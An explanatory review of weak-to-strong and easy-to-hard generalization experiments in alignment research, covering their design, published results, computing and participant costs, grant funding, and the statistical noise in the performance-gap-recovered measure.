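# Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard experiments as low-cost templates for academic alignment papers

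## How weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard experiments work

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels performs better than the weaker model. AI alignment researchers study it because it resembles a problem they expect to face later, in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The standard experiment comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023), in which small language models supervised large ones. A related design, easy-to-hard generalization, gives a model only easy problems with reliable answers and then tests it on hard problems. Both designs use existing models and datasets and need no human participants, and many university groups have adopted them.

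### Supervising work that nobody can check

Developers steer today's language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure depends on raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In a talk that previewed the paper, also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns (2023) illustrated this with a snippet of code that doubles a number. A person can check by reading it whether it does what the user asked. If a future model writes a million lines of intricate code, its human supervisor may be unable to judge whether the code follows the instructions, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. The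 supervisor's ratings would still carry some information but would also contain mistakes, and it is unclear what a very capable model would learn from them.

Nobody can directly test how well humans supervise superhuman models, because those models do not exist. In Burns's account, most earlier work was either theory about future systems, with no experiments to correct it, or experiments on current systems, whose output people can mostly check. The 2023 design uses two existing models, with GPT-2, an early and small language model, standing in for the human and GPT-4 for the superhuman model. GPT-2 is a weak supervisor for GPT-4, as a human would be for a superhuman model.

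### Three training runs and a score

The experiment begins with a task that has known answers, such as yes-or-no questions about a short passage, and two pretrained models, which have learned to predict text from a large corpus but have not been trained on the task. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split the training questions in half.

In the first run, the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) the small model, called the weak supervisor, on the first half of the data with the correct answers, then had it answer the second half. In the second run, they trained the large model, called the strong student, on the weak supervisor's answers, some of which were wrong, and gave it no other information about which answers were right. In the third run, they trained a fresh copy of the large model on correct answers. Its result, called the strong ceiling, estimates the best that the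 large model can do on the task. The researchers then scored all three models against the correct answers on the same test.

The score that summarises the runs is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the strong student 70% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. A negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor. Because PGR is a ratio, accuracies of 78%, 79% and 80% also give 0.5, even though the student improved by only one point, so it helps to see the three accuracies next to any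 PGR.

The formula requires correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have. Burns and colleagues checked their student models against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, but left GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

Training pushes the student to reproduce the supervisor's answers, and a student that reproduced all of them would have a PGR of exactly 0. The student might still beat its supervisor because, as a large model, it may have learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task to do. Whether flawed labels can do that depends on the kind of flaw, as Burns and colleagues showed in a small experiment on science questions. When they made wrong labels by flipping correct ones at random, the errors had no pattern for the student to learn,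 and it became much more accurate than its labels. When they instead built the supervisor so that the student could reproduce all of its answers, the student hardly improved on it, even though the labels were equally accurate.

### The results of December 2023

The OpenAI team used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, on three kinds of task. The first was 22 public language datasets, which the team converted into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to give the best move. The third was reward modelling on the company's ChatGPT data, where the model had to predict which of two replies a human rater preferred.

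Students trained on the weak labels with no added technique beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely by task. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, and fell as the student got larger. On reward modelling, PGR was usually around 10% and almost never passed 20%. Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers align models, and Burns and colleagues read the results as evidence that plain RLHF would scale poorly to superhuman models.

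The paper's highest headline figure came from a change to the training objective. The confidence loss is an extra term that rewards the student for confident predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. The full objective is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat{f})$$

where $f$ is the student's predicted probability, $f_w$ is the weak label, $\hat{f}$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between a prediction and its target. The weight $\alpha$ climbs from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For most of its training, then, a very large student fits its own rounded guesses three times as heavily as it fits the supervisor's labels.

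The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. The 25% is lower than the "about half" above because PGR on these tasks rose with the size of the supervisor, and this supervisor was the smallest. In Burns's example from the talk, a supervisor with about 60% accuracy produced a student with over 80%.

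Burns and colleagues reported that the method improved results on about three quarters of the language datasets, but did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. The method is also partly tailored to the test format, because they set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". That is right only because they had balanced the datasets beforehand. They found that this threshold made little difference in most cases but a large difference in a few, and they considered the method practical only for tasks with a small number of possible answers. For reward modelling they needed a different approach. Extra training on the text of the replies, without the raters' preferences, added about 10 to 20 points of PGR, which left most of the gap open.

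### Two disanalogies

A disanalogy is a way in which the experiment differs from humans supervising a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues highlighted two, asked for follow-up work on both, and warned that either could make their results look too good.

Imitation saliency concerns the supervisor's errors. A future model trained on a great deal of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included. Human labels could then train it to predict the human's answer instead of giving its own best answer. Today's large models have had no comparable training in predicting small models, so they may avoid this failure more easily than future models will. The 2023 data fit that worry, since larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although the training pushed all of them to agree.

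In an appendix, Burns and colleagues made the weak supervisor's errors easy to copy by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer. This removed nearly all of the headline effect. Average PGR fell from roughly 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from roughly 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The result probably overstates the danger, because no real supervisor would state its answers in the questions.

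Today's models learn mostly from text that people wrote, which very likely includes human-level answers to questions much like those in the test sets (simple science questions, for instance). With such pretraining leakage, the weak labels only have to bring out something the student has already seen. A superhuman model's most important abilities may have no such examples behind them, because no person could have written the examples. If the model acquired these abilities in some other way, such as reinforcement learning, weak labels might bring them out less easily.

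The paper also reports a first check that used image recognition in place of language. AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised a classifier built on DINO, a vision model trained on images without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the ceiling was 74.9% and the student reached 64.2%, a PGR of 41.5%. With a smaller DINO model, the PGR was 57.8%. So the effect does not require labelled examples in pretraining, at least for pictures of things that people can already name. It is still unknown whether the effect extends to abilities that people lack.

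### Easy problems in place of a weak model

Weak-to-strong experiments train a student on labels that contain errors, while easy-to-hard experiments train it on correct labels that cover only the easy questions. Burns and colleagues relate the two designs by supposing a weak supervisor that often gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong. If it labelled only the easy questions, its labels would be reliable, and the problem would be whether the student can apply what it learned to the hard ones. Burns and colleagues could not tell which design would prove more relevant to the real problem.

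Easy-to-hard experiments need no weak model, because many datasets already record how difficult each question is. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used the American school grade of science questions (grades 3 to 5 as easy, grade 8 as hard), high school against college for exam questions in science and mathematics, and the number of reasoning steps for word problems. They gave a model easy examples, hard examples or none at all, and tested it each time on hard questions. Their score is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

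$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

This measure has the same form as PGR, but its floor is the untrained large model's score instead of the weak supervisor's. Suppose a large model scores 75% with no training on the task and has a ceiling of 80%, while its weak supervisor scores 60%. If the large model still scores 75% after training on the supervisor's labels, its PGR is 0.75, even though the training has not improved its score. With the untrained score as the floor, the recovery is 0. Hase and colleagues chose this floor because they had seen large untrained models far outperform small trained ones.

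Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The share recovered (SGR) was lower when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college-level questions, it was 74% with grade 8 examples and 57% with grade 3 examples.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition mathematics problems rated from level 1 to level 5. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and withheld the solutions to levels 4 and 5. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so they trained a reward model on the easy problems and used it to pick or reinforce solutions to the hard ones. A model with 34 billion parameters scored 52.5% on a test of all five levels when the reward model ranked 1,024 attempts per problem. They chose not to report a measure like PGR because models with only easy supervision sometimes beat models trained on every level, which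 meant the latter's performance was not a true ceiling.

Later evidence is less favourable. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions from how thousands of language models had answered them, then sorted each of six datasets into ten bins by difficulty. Training on one bin helped mostly on neighbouring bins. The benefit shrank for more distant bins, and the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. Human ratings of difficulty matched the model-based estimates poorly.

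Human difficulty is the relevant kind for the oversight problem, since it determines what people can label. But if many questions that people find hard are no harder for a model than the ones it trained on, success on them is weaker evidence of easy-to-hard generalization. Human and model difficulty differ only partly, since Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as human-rated difficulty rose. Some of the disagreement may also come from the training method. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small problem instances improved results on larger ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning.

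The easy-to-hard design leaves out imitation saliency, because correct labels contain no errors to copy, but pretraining leakage remains. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their test questions were in the models' training data, and they explain their result by saying that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already had. People have also already answered their "hard" questions, since otherwise nobody could mark the test.

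By 2025 the weak-to-strong experiment had become a template. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) uses the original analogy, in which the small model stands for the human and the large one for the superhuman model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps three of OpenAI's language datasets but changes the training rule, so that the student uses its own answer wherever it appears to know the correct one. Papers like these, which keep the design but change the method, loss or task, can be called variant papers. A disanalogy test checks whether a known difference from the real problem changes the result. Why did groups with few GPUs adopt this particular design? And did publication incentives lead them to write variant papers rather than run disanalogy tests?

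## What the experiments cost and who paid for them

Burns and colleagues listed the practical advantages of the weak-to-strong design alongside its disanalogies, and most of the advantages relate to low cost. Burns said in his talk that the work needs little computing power or setup and is "very accessible to academics outside of industry". He added that it is more like ordinary machine learning than any other alignment research he knew of, so newcomers could contribute without first learning the field. OpenAI supported such work with free code and a $10 million grant programme.

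### What each advantage saves

The design works with any pair of weak and strong models, so a group can use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train, instead of a frontier model such as GPT-4. Burns and colleagues add that researchers can easily study scaling by repeating the experiment with larger and smaller pairs.

A group that trains a downloaded open-weight model on its own machine also avoids most of the paperwork that comes with access schemes. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to frontier AI, examined 15 schemes that might give researchers advanced models or the computing power to run them. Ten met its criteria, and frontier laboratories ran six of those. According to the study, a scheme's statistics can count an award as access even when no research follows, for instance because the university cannot clear the account for the intended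 group.

A small model stands in for the human, so researchers don't have to recruit, pay or schedule anyone. Burns and colleagues name fast feedback as the main benefit. A researcher can get a first score for a new training method on the day they think of it.

The design also suits any task that has known answers and a way to score a model's answers against them. Public datasets supply both, so the group does not have to write questions or hire annotators, and a program does the scoring. Moving to a new task mostly means downloading another dataset.

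The last advantage on the list is that success would be useful before superhuman models exist. If developers could align GPT-4 with GPT-3-level supervision, aligning today's models would be more convenient. A group can therefore justify the work without relying on a forecast about superhuman AI, which may help when it applies for funding or submits to a general machine learning conference.

Burns and colleagues released their code with the paper to make it easy for others to start. *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a beginner's guide on the forum LessWrong, explains how to run the code on one rented graphics card after a one-line fix. The guide's first result was 65.5% accuracy for a GPT-2 student, compared with 65.0% for its supervisor and 69.9% for the ceiling.

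All these savings come from the experiment's design, which works with models of any size, but the published results may not hold for small models. The confidence loss did not help smaller students, so a group with two small models can run the experiment cheaply and still not reproduce the paper's main effect.

### The bill for computing

Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the model.

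Take a student with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 10,000 examples, each 200 tokens long. Three passes through the data, or epochs, come to 6 million tokens. The run then needs

6 × 8 billion × 6 million ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the peak speed of an A100, a data-centre GPU common in universities, as 310 trillion operations a second. Training never reaches that peak. If the GPU sustains 40% of it, or about 125 trillion operations a second, the run takes 38 minutes.

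EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used 21 language datasets and trained an 8-billion-parameter student and a ceiling model on each, with a half-billion-parameter supervisor. A group repeating this design would need 42 large runs, which would take 27 hours on one GPU. The supervisor is a sixteenth of the student's size, so training it on all 21 datasets would add less than an hour. Testing is also quick because the model only has to read the questions. At the same speed, the large model would get through 1,000 test questions in under half a minute.

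GPU rental prices rose during 2026, but renting for this few hours still costs little. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100, the A100's successor, from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026. At the new price, 27 hours would cost about $120.

A published paper usually compares several training methods and repeats each run with different random starting points. With five methods and three repeats, covering the 21 datasets takes 315 student runs and 63 ceiling runs.

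| Study | Large training runs | GPU-hours | Cost at $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset, one student and one ceiling | 2 | 1.3 | $6 |
| 21 datasets, one student and one ceiling each | 42 | 27 | $120 |
| 21 datasets, five methods, three repeats | 378 | 242 | $1,090 |
| The same study with inefficient code | 378 | 585 | $2,600 |

The last row allows for slower training, because Khandelwal and colleagues found that training with default settings took about six times as long as estimates of this type made at the GPU's peak speed. At a sixth of peak speed, every run in the table takes about 2.4 times as long as it does at 40%. They measured training from scratch, so the factor for fine-tuning may differ, and very small batches could increase it.

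Other assumptions make the bill too high. The table charges an H100 price for A100 speeds, although in Khandelwal and colleagues' measurements one H100 finished in 34 days a job that took one A100 72 days. Other suppliers may also charge less than Nebius. The Russian technology site ixbt, in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), cites market data showing that an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents have risen 35% since January, while ixbt's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%, though both cite the same data provider. Even if rents doubled, the 42-run study would cost a few hundred dollars.

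Memory is a tighter limit than speed. Ordinary fine-tuning stores several other numbers alongside each parameter, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter student. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes. Most small groups avoid this problem with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The frozen model takes about 16 gigabytes, which leaves enough room on a single GPU for the rest.

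### What university groups have

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 and asked what they could use for a single experiment. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. The 378-run study in the table would take two and a half days on four GPUs, or six days with inefficient code. A typical respondent could therefore run it and still have time to fix mistakes.

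Few of these researchers would pay the rental price, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing and relied on machines their institutions owned. Some waited two or three days for a free GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. For 41%, the university's cluster could not spread one job over several machines, and one respondent complained that this made models above 7 billion parameters hard to fit. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their clusters at 3 out of 5 or lower. A professor at an American liberal arts college with no cluster had four consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer.

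The survey is small. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and about 60% of respondents were PhD students. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study. It covers 5,889 published papers on foundation models (large models that researchers adapt to many tasks) from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, the same number as in the survey.

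That median probably understates what the projects used. Only about one paper in six states how many GPUs it used. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors and could compare 140 of their answers with the papers. In 46% of those cases, the author reported more GPUs than the paper did. Some respondents said they had used the extra GPUs for experiments left out of the final version. A weak-to-strong project will have such experiments too, so a group can expect to spend several times what its published runs cost.

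In the same survey, the median project took 123 days and had four contributors, so two and a half days of computing is a small part of the work. A group that adopts the weak-to-strong design will mostly be limited by the time its members need to choose a method, write the code and prepare the paper.

There is little newer evidence on university computing. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, an article for the Computing Community Consortium, repeat the four-GPU and 85% figures for academic hardware, which they attribute to a 2024 survey, and add no new measurement. They also report on shared national facilities in the United States, where a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. From 2014 to 2023, though, researchers at the most research-intensive universities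 used about three quarters of the computing time on national systems, so a group elsewhere may depend more on its own department's machine.

Training a model from scratch costs far more than fine-tuning one, which limits the disanalogies a small group can test. The most direct test of pretraining leakage would be to pretrain a student on text without human-level answers to the test tasks, then supervise it with a weak model. Khandelwal and colleagues found that pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model takes 18 days on four A100s, even with well-chosen settings, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes 170 days. On a single rented H100, the smaller model would take 34 days and cost about $3,700 at the October 2026 price, about 30 times the cost of the whole 42-run study. It might also be too weak to show anything.

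Testing imitation saliency takes little compute by comparison, because a training run costs about the same when the supervisor's answer is added to each question, as in Burns and colleagues' appendix. Leakage can also be partly tested with little compute, using the LessWrong guide's instructions for the image-recognition experiment. Computing costs could therefore explain why few groups pretrain their own students, but not a preference for variant papers over tests of imitation saliency.

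### What human participants would cost

The closest alternative, sandwiching, uses real people. Burns and colleagues describe it as similar to their own design and credit it to Cotra (2021) and Bowman (2022). In sandwiching, a model is better at some task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the model to answer questions that are too hard for them alone, and the researchers compare those answers with the experts' to find out whether the non-experts got reliable work from the model.

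Each stage adds work or expense that the weak-to-strong design avoids. The group has to get ethics approval, recruit non-experts and pay them, build an interface, and find experts or a dataset that experts have already checked. It usually has to recruit new people to test a revised method, because those who have seen the questions can no longer serve as fresh subjects.

Even simple research with human participants costs more than the 42-run study. Hao and colleagues needed approval from a university ethics board for their survey and gave each of the 229 respondents a $20 gift card, about $4,600 in total. An oversight experiment requires hours of concentrated work from each participant. If a group compared two methods, with 30 people on each, and paid everyone $20 an hour for four hours, the participants alone would cost $4,800, and each further method would add $2,400. These rates are assumed,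 but the total would have to fall by a factor of 40 to match the $120 of computing. Ethics review and recruitment can also take weeks, and that delay may matter more to a PhD student than the money.

For that price the group gets human errors, which a small model's errors may not resemble. People get tired, share misconceptions and can be persuaded by a fluent wrong answer. Imitation saliency concerns errors of this kind, and lower computing costs won't make them easier to collect.

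The two approaches can be combined. Burns and colleagues suggest that later work could use weak labels from people, such as third graders. If adults labelled 10,000 examples at 30 seconds each for $20 an hour, one dataset would cost about $1,700 and all 21 about $35,000. A group could then train any number of student models on the same labels. One such dataset would cost less than the two-method study with participants. The experiment would omit the conversation between person and model that sandwiching experiments study, but its labels would contain real human mistakes.

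### The Fast Grants

Hao and colleagues found that only about 15% of foundation-model papers named a type of funder. Of those, about 85% had government money, 29% had company money and 10% had foundation money; a paper could have several funders. Governments are thus the usual source, and it was less common for a company to publish a research design and offer academics money to work on it at the same time.

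OpenAI announced its *Superalignment Fast Grants* alongside its weak-to-strong paper in December 2023. Together with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, it offered $10 million for work on the alignment and safety of superhuman AI. University laboratories, non-profit organisations and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was looking for people new to the field. It listed weak-to-strong generalization first among its research directions, ahead of interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (the use of AI to help people judge other AI systems).

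*OpenAI Says It Will Pay Researchers To Make Superintelligent AI Systems Safe*, in IBTimes UK, gave the application deadline as 18 February, about two months after the announcement. OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline. Projects could run for one or two years, according to *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a University of Technology Sydney notice to its researchers. It is less certain who put up the money. A commenter under a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, but OpenAI's announcement does not give a split.

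In a talk a few days before the paper came out, Burns promised that OpenAI would award more than $2 million in prizes for the best follow-up work on the paper over the following year, besides $7 million in grants for alignment more broadly. According to a later note on the transcript, the prize money went into the Fast Grants instead. These grants were also open to people studying honesty, adversarial robustness or interpretability.

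The grants were large for experiments of this size. At the October 2026 rental price, the $75,000 for research costs in one fellowship would pay for more than 16,000 GPU-hours, enough to run the 42-run study about 600 times. The stipend paid for the student's time, which was scarcer than computing. At $75,000 a year, one student's time for a median project of 123 days costs about $25,000, more than 20 times the computing bill for the 378-run study. If the grants increased the number of weak-to-strong papers, it was probably by paying for people's time and showing researchers that a leading laboratory wanted the work.

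The programme's outcome is harder to establish than its terms. The call describes what OpenAI hoped to fund, and groups could apply under any of its directions, so the $10 million can't be counted as spending on weak-to-strong research. The experiments are also cheap enough that a group could have run them after being turned down for a grant. On the published timetable, the last two-year projects would have ended in about spring 2026.

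### Later calls for proposals

OpenAI also helped fund the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which announced the first grants in early 2026. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million, with further backing from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The institute oversees the selection of projects, and OpenAI said that its money would not influence it, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The 60 projects received an average of £450,000, and individual grants in the next round were to range from £50,000 to £1 million. Successful teams can also get computing power and mentoring.

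Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions, so about 7% succeeded. The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. OpenAI's call listed one experimental approach first, but the UK programme has spread its money over several disciplines, so a machine learning group with a new loss function has to compete with applicants from all of them.

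General research funding in the United States also became harder to get. Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic computing research, kept its total funding steady in the 2025 financial year but made about 20% fewer new grants. The share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. In March 2026 the Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for AI in science, with a first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer argue that calls like this favour universities with established teams and enough administrators to respond quickly. They also suggest that academics who need grants for promotion may choose fundable topics over those they think most important. They raise this as a concern to investigate and have no data on how often it happens.

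A cheap design is more attractive when grants are scarce. A group that already has four GPUs can run a weak-to-strong study without applying for funding, while a group that wants to pay human participants or pretrain its own models will probably need a grant first.

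## What experiments on small open models can detect

Researchers who use a small open model instead of GPT-4 cannot detect effects that appear only in larger models. Many also use small test sets, which make modest improvements hard to distinguish from chance. These limits matter more for the new training methods proposed in variant papers than for the basic weak-to-strong effect, which is easy to reproduce.

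### A replication with an 8-billion-parameter student

EleutherAI repeated OpenAI's language experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the strong student. It used the same 22 datasets, a second version of one of them (the science dataset SciQ, run with and without a supporting passage), and two others, for a total of 25. It scored each model by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

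On four datasets, three of them about ethics, all three models scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. On each of the other 21, the student beat its supervisor, so PGR was positive. If student and supervisor were equally good and the datasets were independent, the chance of the student winning all 21 would be about one in two million. Some of the datasets are closely related, so the true probability is higher, but two small open models are clearly enough to show weak-to-strong generalization. By default, EleutherAI trained its students with the confidence loss at a weight of 0.5, so this was not purely a test of plain training.

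PGR also depends on when training stops, because a student that trains for too long starts to copy its supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues gained about 10 points of PGR when they used the correct answers instead of the weak labels to choose the stopping point, which they call cheating. EleutherAI set aside some weak labels to decide when to stop. A group that picked its best checkpoint by test score would report a higher PGR without having a better method.

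EleutherAI then tried to improve on its first result. It had the trained student relabel the training data, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels, which should have contained fewer errors than the supervisor's. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain.

It also compared three training objectives with ordinary cross-entropy, and none was convincingly better. The first was the confidence loss. The second used the student's own probabilities without rounding them, which in effect penalizes uncertain predictions. The third trained the student only on examples it was still unsure about.

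Other attempts used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. EleutherAI took activations from the student's middle layer before fine-tuning and trained the probes to predict the weak labels from them. A simple classifier should learn what the pretrained model already represents well more easily than it learns the supervisor's particular mistakes. EleutherAI used the probes to answer the test questions directly, to relabel the training data, and to discard the tenth of the training examples on which probe and supervisor disagreed most. All three uses gave poor results overall, although the probes occasionally beat the student on a single dataset.

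EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The results for relabelling and the new losses could also mean that some of these methods help by a point or two, which is too little for the experiment to detect. The probes failed more clearly, because on some datasets their PGR was so low that EleutherAI left the points off its chart.

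### The confidence loss at small scale

EleutherAI had a reason to expect little from the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues had plotted its effect against the computing power used to train each model, as a fraction of GPT-4's, and EleutherAI worked out where its own two models would fall on that chart. It assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that developers increase the amount of training text in proportion to a model's size. Under those assumptions, computing power grows with the square of the number of parameters:

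$$\left(\frac{8 \times 10^9}{2 \times 10^{12}}\right)^2 = 1.6 \times 10^{-5}, \qquad \left(\frac{0.5 \times 10^9}{2 \times 10^{12}}\right)^2 \approx 6 \times 10^{-8}$$

The student would then have about one 60,000th of GPT-4's training compute and 256 times its supervisor's. In that part of the chart, the confidence loss made little difference. The large gains came when GPT-4 learned from supervisors with up to ten million times less compute. This estimate is rough because a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text would belong higher on the compute scale.

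In EleutherAI's experiment, the confidence loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 informative datasets. A paired t-test on the differences gave a p-value of .135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave .079. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the loss made no difference. Neither is below the usual threshold of .05, and EleutherAI called the evidence weak.

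A sign test would have given a different verdict. It counts wins and ignores their size, so it treats the 21 datasets as coin tosses:

$$p = \frac{1}{2^{21}} \sum_{k=16}^{21} \binom{21}{k} = \frac{27{,}896}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx .013$$

The tests give different results because they measure different things. A t-test compares the average difference with the spread of the differences, so a few large drops can cancel many small gains. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, from 1 for the smallest to 21 for the largest. Its p-value implies that the five datasets on which the confidence loss did worse had an average rank of about 15, compared with about 10 for the 16 on which it did better. The confidence loss thus helped on most datasets, but the drops tended to be larger than the gains.

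The p-value is .013 for whether the method usually helps and .135 for whether it helps on average, and a variant paper could report either from the same runs. The lower p-value should also be given somewhat less weight, because a group that tries three worthless losses has about a 4% chance that at least one will win on 16 or more datasets. A two-sided test, which also allows for the loss doing harm, doubles the p-value to .027. It may be fairer here, since Burns and colleagues had found the loss slightly harmful for smaller students.

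Even a firm result at this size would not show what happens in larger models. The confidence loss seems to work better as models grow, but in a 2026 trial, a method that AI agents had developed on small models failed at production scale.

### How much noise PGR contains

PGR divides one difference between scores by another, so small errors in the scores can become large errors in the ratio. Write $P$ for the PGR and $g$ for the gap between the strong ceiling and the weak supervisor. If the measured scores of the student, supervisor and ceiling are off by small amounts $e_S$, $e_W$ and $e_C$, the PGR is off by about

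$$\Delta P \approx \frac{e_S - (1-P)\,e_W - P\,e_C}{g}$$

The student's error counts in full. The supervisor's score appears in both halves of the fraction, so its error partly cancels. If the three errors are independent and have the same standard error $s$, their variances add up to

$$\mathrm{SE}(P) \approx \frac{s\,\sqrt{1 + (1-P)^2 + P^2}}{g}$$

Suppose each model answers 500 test questions and gets about 75% of them right. The standard error of each accuracy is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 500}$, or 1.9 percentage points. With a PGR of 0.5 and a gap of 20 points, the standard error of the PGR is about 0.12, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.73. With a gap of 5 points, the standard error is 0.47, and the interval includes both no recovery and complete recovery.

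| Test questions | 20-point gap | 10-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 8,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Halving the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model requires four times as many test questions for the same precision. The approximation also understates the uncertainty when the gap is small. With 500 questions and a true gap of 5 points, the ceiling model would score below the supervisor in about 3% of repeats, making the PGR meaningless or giving it the wrong sign.

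These figures assume that the three models' errors are independent, but all three answer the same questions. If the test set is easy, all their scores rise together and the PGR hardly changes. When each pair of models has errors with correlation $\rho$, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 0.12 to 0.08 and the 0.47 to 0.34.

A variant paper usually has to show that its method beats an existing one. Suppose the new method raises PGR from 0.5 to 0.6 on a dataset with a 20-point gap, a gain of 2 accuracy points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual significance threshold, a group would need about 7,400 test questions if the two methods' errors were independent, or 3,700 if their correlation were 0.5. Two common benchmarks, ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics), have test sets of about 1,200 and 1,300 questions.

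Averaging over many datasets makes the PGR estimate more precise. With 21 datasets that each have a 20-point gap and 500 questions, the standard error of the average PGR is less than 0.03. But if one of the 21 has a gap of only 5 points, it contributes 44% of the variance of the average. A group can avoid this by reporting the median, as Burns and colleagues did, or by dividing the average gain by the average gap.

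These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test questions. Results also vary with the training examples and the random starting point, and researchers can measure that variation only by repeating the training.

### Easy examples and hard questions

The easy-to-hard study by Hase and colleagues is useful here because it reports how uncertain its ratios are. Its main results come from Llama-2-70b, an open-weight model, and mostly use in-context learning, which places solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. The prompt held ten examples for ARC and for a set of high school and college questions from the MMLU benchmark, and eight for GSM8K and for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions that require several facts. Hase and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random selections of examples.

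A typical run over 2,000 questions took four A6000 GPUs about ten hours. Groups with less compute could use a smaller model, since easy examples recovered close to 100% of the gap on MMLU at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

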